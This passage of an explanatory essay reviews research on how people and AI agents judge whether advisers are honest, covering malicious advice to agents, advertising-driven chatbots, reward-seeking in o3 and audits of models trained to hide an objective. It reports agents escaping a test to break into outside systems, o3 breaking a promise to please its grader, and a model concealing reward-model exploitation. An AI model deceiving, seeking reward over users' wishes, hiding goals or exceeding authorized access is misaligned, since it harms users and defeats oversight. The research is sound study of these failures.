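| Code review | Accept the one proposed change, out of four, that safely fixed a security flaw | 10 | −25.8 points |

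Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Agents that did well on their own were not detectably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in code review. There were so few tasks that differences between individual models could easily be due to chance.

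Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (it would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). On average, the agents rated malicious advice −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They could evidently tell harmful suggestions from useful ones, yet they often followed the harmful ones when nobody asked for a rating. The researchers conclude that the agents naively trusted the adviser instead of evaluating the advice.

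That conclusion is plausible, but the agents had recognized a bad action rather than a motive. Nothing they read showed what the adviser would gain by misleading them. The projected motive model predicts that people in the same position would also take the adviser to be honest, but Robinson and colleagues tested no people. The judges in the clock experiment made a different mistake. They knew each speaker's incentive but gave it too little weight. Asking for a value may also have made the agents think harder about the advice, much as asking people whether a statement is honest makes them think of deceit.

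Robinson and colleagues describe a similar sequence in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real outside systems. Then another agent wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised and set a six-minute deadline. Although the first agent had recognized the harm, it took this as authorization and ran the code without asking whether the other agent had authority to approve it.

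Models can also overlook a flaw in a discussion that they would notice if they reviewed the claim by itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one scenario, a source estimated the share of customers a company kept and gave a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, each caught the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in discussions across three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a source's claim increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

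Sometimes a model noticed the flaw during the discussion and relied on the source anyway. In the customer scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible figure in 15% of its written reasoning, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases. This experiment concerns the quality of evidence rather than motives, but it suggests that a model may recognize a salesman's commission when asked, yet not discount his claims when comparing several offers.

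### Keeping the advice away from the decision

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, which they call a vigilance harness, is a program that asks the model three questions in separate conversations and then chooses an action:

1. It shows the model the advice and asks which action the adviser recommends.
2. Without showing the advice, it asks how valuable that action would be, from −1 to 1. This number is *v*.
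3. Also without showing the advice, it asks what the model would do on its own.
4. It updates λ, its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5.
5. It gives the model's own choice a weight of τ (tau), the model's estimated success rate without advice, and the adviser's choice a weight of λ. It takes the action with the greater weight.

The adviser's arguments therefore never reach the conversations that value the action or choose an alternative. Trust changes according to Bayes' rule, but moves only part of the way to the result:

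updated chance that the adviser is helpful = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (updated chance − λ)

If the model gives the advised action the highest possible value, 1, the updated chance is also 1, and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a value of 0.54, the average for helpful advice, λ rises only to 0.57. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time by itself will therefore overrule the adviser in both shopping and code review, where it makes a single decision, unless it values the advised action above about 0.9. The harness mostly protects the agent by making it ignore advice it disagrees with.

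The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. The success rates below are calculated from the average changes they report.

| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness recovered most of the performance that agents lost to malicious advice. The warning recovered less than half overall and had almost no effect in code review. Robinson and colleagues also write that the harness largely retains the benefit of helpful advice, but their averages do not support this. Agents gained 20 points from a helpful adviser and kept about three of them with the harness. An agent that ignored every adviser would have succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as agents with the harness did, whether the adviser was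 malicious or helpful.

The harness adds 36.4 points when the adviser is malicious and subtracts 17.2 when the adviser is helpful, so it improves results on average if more than 17.2 / (17.2 + 36.4), or about 32%, of advisers are malicious. This may be true of strangers' messages on a site full of scams, but probably not of colleagues who review code. An agent could do better in both settings if it had some idea of an adviser's motives before reading the advice.

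Pradhan and Goley found a similar drawback when they tried to make models more careful. A checklist that named the exact statistical errors lowered some models' trust in impossible figures, but also lowered their trust in valid ones.

### Kinder motives than people see

A model that has not been warned can become suspicious only if it thinks of a motive that nobody has mentioned. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares the motives that people and models attribute to a whistleblower. In the study's scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, and the researchers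 compared their answers with published ratings by two groups, one of 125 people and one of 742.

The models mostly ranked the doctor's character across the four situations as people did, but they attributed different motives to the doctor. On average, they rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. They also rated self-interest lower. In the smaller human sample, people rated a doctor who reported the fraud 0.66 points more hostile toward the colleague than one who kept quiet, and no more eager to help others. Every model rated the doctor who reported as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

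One possible explanation is that models infer hostility but have learned not to express it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this on Gemma 4 12B, a model whose internal activity researchers can examine. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate from this activity how strongly the model represents a given motive. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. They then compared the probe's reading with the rating the model was about to give. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. The table gives the results for a doctor who reported to the hospital.

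| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings overstated the good motives compared with what the probes detected inside the model. For the bad motives, the ratings and probes did not differ significantly. Gemma apparently had hardly any suspicion that the doctor was hostile, so it was not concealing one.

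The result is weaker for self-interest than for hostility. When Wu and Shi added that the doctor and the colleague were rivals for a position, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may miss self-interest that a text only implies. Wu and Shi also examined the internals of only one fairly small model. Four newer Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings, though possibly for a different reason.

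Gemma's free-text answers show more clearly that it rarely mentions a bad motive unless the story gives a reason for one. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was 7% or less. The commission scenarios and the sponsored videos fit the same pattern, in which models use a stated motive well but seldom infer one themselves.

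People are not necessarily right where they differ from the models. The doctor is fictional and has no true motive, and Miller and Ratner's experiments showed that people tend to overestimate self-interest. No one asked whether the whistleblower was telling the truth, because the story presents the fraud as fact. A reader who suspects hostility might still believe the report. But a model that rarely identifies hostility as a motive would have one less reason to check an accusation like Ms. K.'s unless someone told it about the grudge.

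### Truth bias in language models

Early tests of lie detection found that models believe most of what they read, as one would expect if they seldom think of bad motives. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments of whether messages were honest. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest, depending on the instructions, while models judged 67% to 99% honest. GPT-4 also didn't raise the possibility of deception when the researchers had not asked about it, much as truth-default theory predicts for people.

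Later models vary much more. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three sets of instructions. In the main comparison, reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews honest and other models 71%. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern, with its reasoning model, R1, judging 79% honest and its ordinary model, V3, 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 45% honest, and GPT-4.1 judged 91% honest.

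The same model can also be trusting with one kind of statement and suspicious with another. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7% of people's statements about their friends honest, but when it judged interviews with students accused of cheating, it called more than three quarters of the students liars. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that in one of the 12 studies, the model recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. It did especially badly when the mix of lies and truths was realistic, judging only 15.9% of interviews correctly where people judge more than 70% correctly.

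Under the projected motive model, judges should be more suspicious of the accused students than of people describing a friend, who usually have less to gain. Human judges of the cheating tapes still believed about half of the denials, however. Gemini may have reacted to the interrogation rather than to the students' motive, since asking about cheating already implies that it may have happened. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a language model the same transcript twice, once with money at stake and once without.

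A model's instructions can change its truth bias even more than the kind of statement does. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports 39,200 judgments of 700 statements by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before each judgment, the researchers gave the model the principles of one of seven theories of deception. Overall accuracy was 54.6% and truth bias was 58.3%, almost exactly the averages that Bond and DePaulo found for people.

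These averages combine very different results for each theory. Models that received truth-default theory believed 88.1% of the statements, while models that received the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details anyone could check, believed only 32.2%. Average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% whichever theory the models received, and letting them consult passages from the theorists' publications did not improve it. A developer can therefore make a model much more suspicious with a few lines of instructions, but more false accusations will mostly offset the additional lies it catches.

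## AI assistants that serve an advertiser or owner

A company that runs an assistant can instruct it to favor certain products, and the person asking for advice normally sees only the answer. Under the projected motive model, that person will believe the answer unless they see that someone could gain by misleading them.

### The motives people attribute to AI

In marketing research that predates ChatGPT, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek's *Bad News?* (2023) compared customers' responses to offers from AI and human agents. Customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded more favorably to a human when the offer was better than expected. The researchers concluded that customers saw less selfishness behind the AI's bad offers and less kindness behind its good ones. In the University of Kentucky's *AI bot vs live agent*, Garvey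 describes this as a possible "blind spot" that leads people to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human.

These experiments concern resentment more than belief, because a disappointing price is not a lie. They may also apply less well to current assistants. Garvey and colleagues found that people attributed stronger intentions to an AI with humanlike features, and the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns companies that such features can arouse suspicion when the news is bad. Because today's assistants hold conversations, they may seem humanlike enough for people to suspect them of selfish motives.

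Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and all had been told which kind of adviser to expect. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human's at 4.35. They hardly suspected either of trying to manipulate them, with ratings of 1.41 for the AI and 1.58 for the human, a difference that could be due to chance.

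Only one of the four statements behind the trust rating concerned the adviser's motives. The others concerned honesty, competence and giving the best answer, and the AI had an advantage on those because it wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. Neither adviser gained anything from the donation, so the experiment didn't test whether people would overlook a real motive. People trusted the AI more, but average donations were similar with AI advice, human advice and no advice.

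The ratings suggest that agreement keeps suspicion low. Participants considered an adviser less manipulative if they thought it agreed with them, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, and the humans did so in 47%. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37. A company that profits when people enjoy using its assistant could gain from such agreement, and users would probably take it as a sign of good faith.

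People think of commercial motives when a researcher brings up advertising. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and only 4% called them acceptable. Over a third of the written comments mentioned trust and objectivity. One respondent feared making biased choices because people who trust AI often fail to notice hidden ads. When seven people tried a product-advice chatbot for *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), one saw no "agenda or narrative" in its answers, while two said a real shop's chatbot might steer them toward expensive options. These small samples show that at least some people can name the motive, but not whether they think of it while choosing a product.

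### A gain that belongs to someone else

A car salesman's motive is easy to see, because he earns a commission on the sale. An AI assistant gains nothing itself by recommending one mattress over another, so a user who looks only for the assistant's own motive will find no reason to doubt it. The gain goes to the company that runs the assistant, or to an advertiser that pays the company.

A shop assistant on a fixed salary may still recommend whatever the manager wants to sell off, but being in the shop reminds the customer of the manager's interest. Someone who uses the same AI assistant for homework, a medical question and a mattress has no such reminder. The AI assistant is more like the stock analysts whose banks had dealings with the companies they rated, an incentive that small investors seem to have overlooked.

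The projected motive model refers only to the speaker's motive, so it needs a small extension to cover these cases. If listeners also consider what the people who control the speaker would gain, thinking of the owner should make them suspicious. If they consider only the speaker, they should keep believing an assistant even when they could name its owner. No one appears to have tested directly whether listeners consider the owner's motive.

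The rational model of advice shows how far the mistake could mislead a user. The company's reward replaces the adviser's, and the adviser's benevolence becomes the weight the company has told the assistant to give the user's interests. In the earlier example, a user who believed the assistant was a benevolent adviser with no commission would estimate an 88% chance that a recommended product is good. If the company had told the assistant to weigh a large commission heavily, the chance would be only 50%.

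Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparing what happens with and without such instructions:

influence = chance of the product with the intervention − chance of the product without it

ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation or other context, and π (pi) the intervention, such as an instruction to favor a sponsor. The symbol ∅ means no intervention. A user sees only one answer, so they can't calculate the difference. Qiu and Mei point out that the influence doesn't require an advertiser, because a company can favor its own products and outsiders can manipulate the pages an assistant reads. An assistant can also influence a user without naming a product, by framing a whole category favorably or directing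 the user to a particular website.

### Which assistants carry advertising

Advertising in assistants is now common, although the companies say they keep ads separate from the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first ads in February, for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83). Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to ten more countries that month (Sood, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, 2026).

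The table combines these sources with the company statements that Qiu and Mei collected. The AI Overviews entry and those below it describe the situation in May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | It labels ads as sponsored, and they do not influence answers |
| Google AI Mode | Beside AI-generated results and, in the US, during follow-up questions | It will label ads clearly |
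| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary | It selects ads through its existing auctions |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Chats may affect which ads people see on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings with direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
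| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers |

Google's Gemini app may be the next assistant to show ads. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, describes a Google DeepMind job listing that reveals plans for ads based on users' conversations.

A labeled ad below an answer shows whose interest the ad serves, but not whether the answer is independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the ads and another writes the replies, so that slow ad selection doesn't delay a reply. This separation supports Altman's promise, but users can't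 check whether he is keeping it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that nobody without access to the training process can tell whether a company has tilted the answers slightly toward a product.

Users therefore have to trust the company, which has an apparent motive of its own. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics," but gave no figures. Companies can also change their rules. In February, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health and other sensitive topics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise about answers.

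*Ads for Agents* (2026) examines MCP servers, programs that connect language models to outside tools and data. Some of these servers put ads in the results they return to the model. The user may then get a recommendation without seeing the ad behind it, and has to rely on the model to recognize the advertiser's motive.

### A chatbot with books to promote

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a company removes the boundary between ads and answers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who often read e-books and had each of them choose one from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. A computer randomly made a fifth of the displayed books "sponsored," so these were no better or worse on average than the others. The experiment had five conditions:

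1. Participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
2. They talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
3. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
4. The chatbot had the same instruction, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books.
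5. The researchers told the chatbot both to persuade participants and to hide that it was doing so.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column of the table shows the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

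| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

By Qiu and Mei's definition, the instruction to persuade had an influence of 34.4 percentage points (61.2 − 26.8). Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Only 22.3% of the participants who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its aim. Those who noticed the open persuasion usually knew which books the chatbot favored, so the main failure was not becoming suspicious at all.

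The chatbots made few demonstrably false claims, and made them only about 3 percentage points more often about sponsored books than about others. Much more often, they praised sponsored books lavishly, connected them to the reader's tastes, or made flattering claims that nobody could check from the catalog. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These last two tactics were the most strongly correlated with readers choosing a sponsored book, though the researchers did not vary the tactics themselves. A reader who checked every statement would have found few errors but still received a slanted comparison.

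These results fit the idea that people overlook an owner's motive, but they don't establish it. Salvi and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the chatbot or its owner stood to gain, and they didn't include a human bookseller paid to promote the same titles. Without that comparison, the experiment can show that people often follow a persuasive AI, but not that they trust an AI more than a salesman.

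The fourth condition is harder for the projected motive model to explain. Participants knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books and could see which ones, yet more than half chose one of them. The 5.7-point drop from the condition without labels was not statistically significant. A modest benefit remains possible, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points and the researchers ran the labeled condition about three weeks later. But the labels clearly did not bring choices of promoted books back to the level seen with the neutral chatbot.

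One reason may be that participants had little to lose, since they were choosing a free book and a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other. Someone could see the label, recognize the motive and still want the book without being fooled. Salvi and colleagues suggest instead that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. The label identified the promoted book but didn't disclose that the chatbot's caveats about the other four were also meant to promote it.

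Some evidence supports this explanation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels. If the labels had already told people everything that mattered, the debriefing should have had less effect in that condition. Among people who had used the search page, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant, perhaps because they already expected shops to arrange their results for profit. Still, most people who had kept their book kept it again, so learning the motive did not make them reject the advice entirely.

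### When people learn whose interest an assistant serves

Some evidence suggests that people become suspicious if they learn enough about what an assistant is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 political proposals with a chatbot that argued for it. All of them knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the proposal. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

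One group saw no further notice. A second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label was modeled on a rule in the European Union's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

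| What participants saw | Average increase in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no detectable effect, probably because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. But the instructions cut the chatbot's influence in half. People who read them found the conversation more manipulative and silently argued with it more. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They evidently held the people behind the chatbot responsible, so listeners can take a speaker's owner into account when someone gives them a reason to.

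But knowing who owns the system doesn't fully explain this effect. Everyone had heard about the campaign, and those who knew only that still moved about 13 points toward its position. Because no group lacked this information, the experiment can't show how much suspicion it caused. The instructions also included an order to conceal the goal, which is direct evidence of an attempt to mislead, not just of a motive. Most people would distrust a salesman who showed them such an order, whatever his commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the aim, the method and the concealment.

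This may explain why their disclosure worked better than the labels on the books. Shoppers who see "Sponsored" learn that someone paid, while participants who read the instructions learned what the chatbot was about to do to them. People may also guard their political views more carefully than their choice of a free novel. In a fair comparison, shoppers would see the chatbot's full instructions before it recommended anything, and would preferably be spending their own money.

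Outside an experiment, the company would have to write this disclosure itself, and a company that wants to mislead people has a reason to leave things out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Another reason for caution is that human advisers in the house-price experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest. The chatbot in this study could not do so because it received no information about which notice the participant had seen.

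Users can also protect themselves without knowing the motive. In a test of 23 models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company deploying them gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up by testing four short requests that a user could add. The most effective one reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A table comparing the flights makes a doubled fare hard to miss, whoever profits from it. A table would help less with choosing a novel, because the bias would be in the descriptions and there is no single figure to compare.

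## AI systems whose goals cannot be read from the situation

A user who knows which company runs an assistant can guess what the company would gain from a slanted answer. But training can also give a language model goals that no company chose, and the user may see no sign of them in the conversation.

### What judging by motive requires

Judging honesty by motive works well only under three conditions:

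1. The listener can guess what the speaker wants.
2. The listener can see what the truth would cost the speaker.
3. Speakers rarely say false things when they have nothing to gain.

The car buyer can safely assume that the salesman wants money, that admitting to an accident would lower the price, and that the salesman is unlikely to invent an accident for no reason.

People can usually guess what a stranger wants because they want much the same things. Nearly everyone would like more money, less punishment and the good opinion of others, so listeners can start by imagining themselves in the speaker's place, and will often guess the motive correctly. This fails when the speaker has a less obvious aim, as when a teenager confesses to protect someone else. It can also mislead people who assume that others lie as often as they do.

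A language model's behavior was shaped by the scores it received in training, which the user has never seen. Imagining oneself in the model's place is therefore a poor way to start judging its honesty. The model doesn't have to pay rent or fear prison, so the user will probably conclude that it has nothing to gain by lying.

Users can't easily tell what an AI system stands to lose by telling the truth. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug when it has not. If admissions of failure earned low scores in training, the model may have learned to avoid them, even though the agent isn't paid and would seem to lose nothing by admitting failure.

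The third condition holds well for people, who are nearly always honest when the truth suits them. Language models, however, also produce falsehoods that benefit nobody. They sometimes cite an article that doesn't exist, with plausible authors, title and year. A colleague who did this would almost certainly be lying, because few people make such a detailed mistake. A reader who sees no reason for anyone to invent a reference can therefore fairly safely trust one from a colleague, but not one from a model. The model's false reference may also be a mistake rather than a lie.

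### Statements that contradict a model's beliefs

Researchers can't tell a model's lies from its mistakes without some measure of what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, objected that many tests of honesty really measured accuracy. Their test first draws out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. A model has lied if it gives the right answer at first and a wrong one under pressure, but it is honest and mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

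*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts the test's more than 1,500 examples into six kinds. Some ask about well-known facts in a situation that invites a lie. Others ask the model to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, spread misinformation, or defend something false it has already said. In the last kind, private instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something different.

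Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many models that did well on earlier tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. Developers have since replaced the models of early 2025, so these results don't reliably show how often current assistants lie.

The measure of belief also has a weakness, because it is only another of the model's answers. A model that gave false answers in both steps would pass as honestly mistaken. When a model does contradict itself, anyone who reads the whole text can often find the reason, because the pressure is written there. The judges in the clock experiment could likewise identify the pressure once they had seen the instructor. A user who sees only the answer can't, and if the reason lies in the model's training, even reading every instruction would not reveal it.

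### How training creates goals nobody stated

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and a program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader is usually an automated check, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. Developers choose it to represent what they want, but the model may learn something else that earns the same scores.

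*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right, a goal nobody had given it. As long as the coin stayed there, an observer could not have told whether the agent was after the coin or just running to the right.

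A language model can learn to pursue the grader's approval in the same way. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research call this reward-seeking, which means the model does what it expects its grader to score well, even against the wishes of users or developers. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

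Graders and users seldom disagree openly. When both want working code, a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that serves the user will write the same program. Their motives are then as hard to tell apart as those of an honest and a dishonest car salesman. To learn which goal a model has, researchers need a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior.

### Teaching o3 that its grader and its developers disagree

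Højmark and colleagues created such situations by changing what versions of o3 believed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wanted another. A second set reversed the two preferences.
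2. They trained one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. If G is the grader, D the developer and *f* a style, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of *f* when G wants *f* and D does not − rate of *f* when D wants *f* and G does not

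A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models that were told them often suspected a test. One model called a stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another sided with users, which looked like loyalty to them, but it had reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

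The documents also had to give two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that adopts the grader's style might then be assuming that users like it too.

The researchers tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in every possible pair. Testing each pair in three styles and both directions took 36 trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

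The researchers also used the method on honesty, a less trivial matter than quotation marks. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
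|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership condemned lying, then reasoned that the tests would fail without the tool. It made the promise and broke it, and its reasoning included the sentence "This is explicit deception."

The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion did not make it dishonest. Its behavior changed in the second copy, which learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that copy would have seen it keep its word 91% of the time and might have thought it trustworthy.

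A supervisor who knew that the task required the tool might well have doubted the promise, because wanting to finish a task is a familiar motive. But the copies' honesty depended heavily on what the model thought a grader would reward, which the supervisor could not have seen.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please one known party and tested whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In the first, the average grader gap for one style rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. In the second, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

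The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was small and inconsistent. The table shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on a party absent from the conversation, but it does not show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because OpenAI trained that version further.

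### Searching for an objective that a model conceals

Højmark and colleagues knew which two goals they wanted to compare, but an auditor who examines a new model usually doesn't know which goals to look for, and the model may conceal them. To study this problem, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret objective and had four teams investigate it, as they report in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

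According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from made-up documents about 52 biases of reward models, the AI systems that stand in for human raters in training. The documents described reward models as giving higher scores to responses with movie recommendations, for instance, or numbers with unnecessary decimals. Further training taught the model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

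An ordinary user would have been very unlikely to guess this objective. In an example from the replication, which used a different base model, the model explained photosynthesis, gave one figure both as a percentage and as odds, and then recommended documentaries. A tester asked why. Before its concealment training, the model answered that reward models favored such things. Afterward, it said that odds were a helpful way to express probability and that documentaries were a good way to learn more. A person might give the same reasons, and a listener who judged the model as a person would probably have accepted them.

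*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave an AI agent the same challenge to learn which tools mattered. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings. The most important tools were a search of the model's training data and methods for examining its internal activity, neither of which is available to someone who is just talking to a model.

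Conversation can be enough to reveal behavior that is less well hidden. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, and these continuations sometimes revealed what the model would not admit in a chat.

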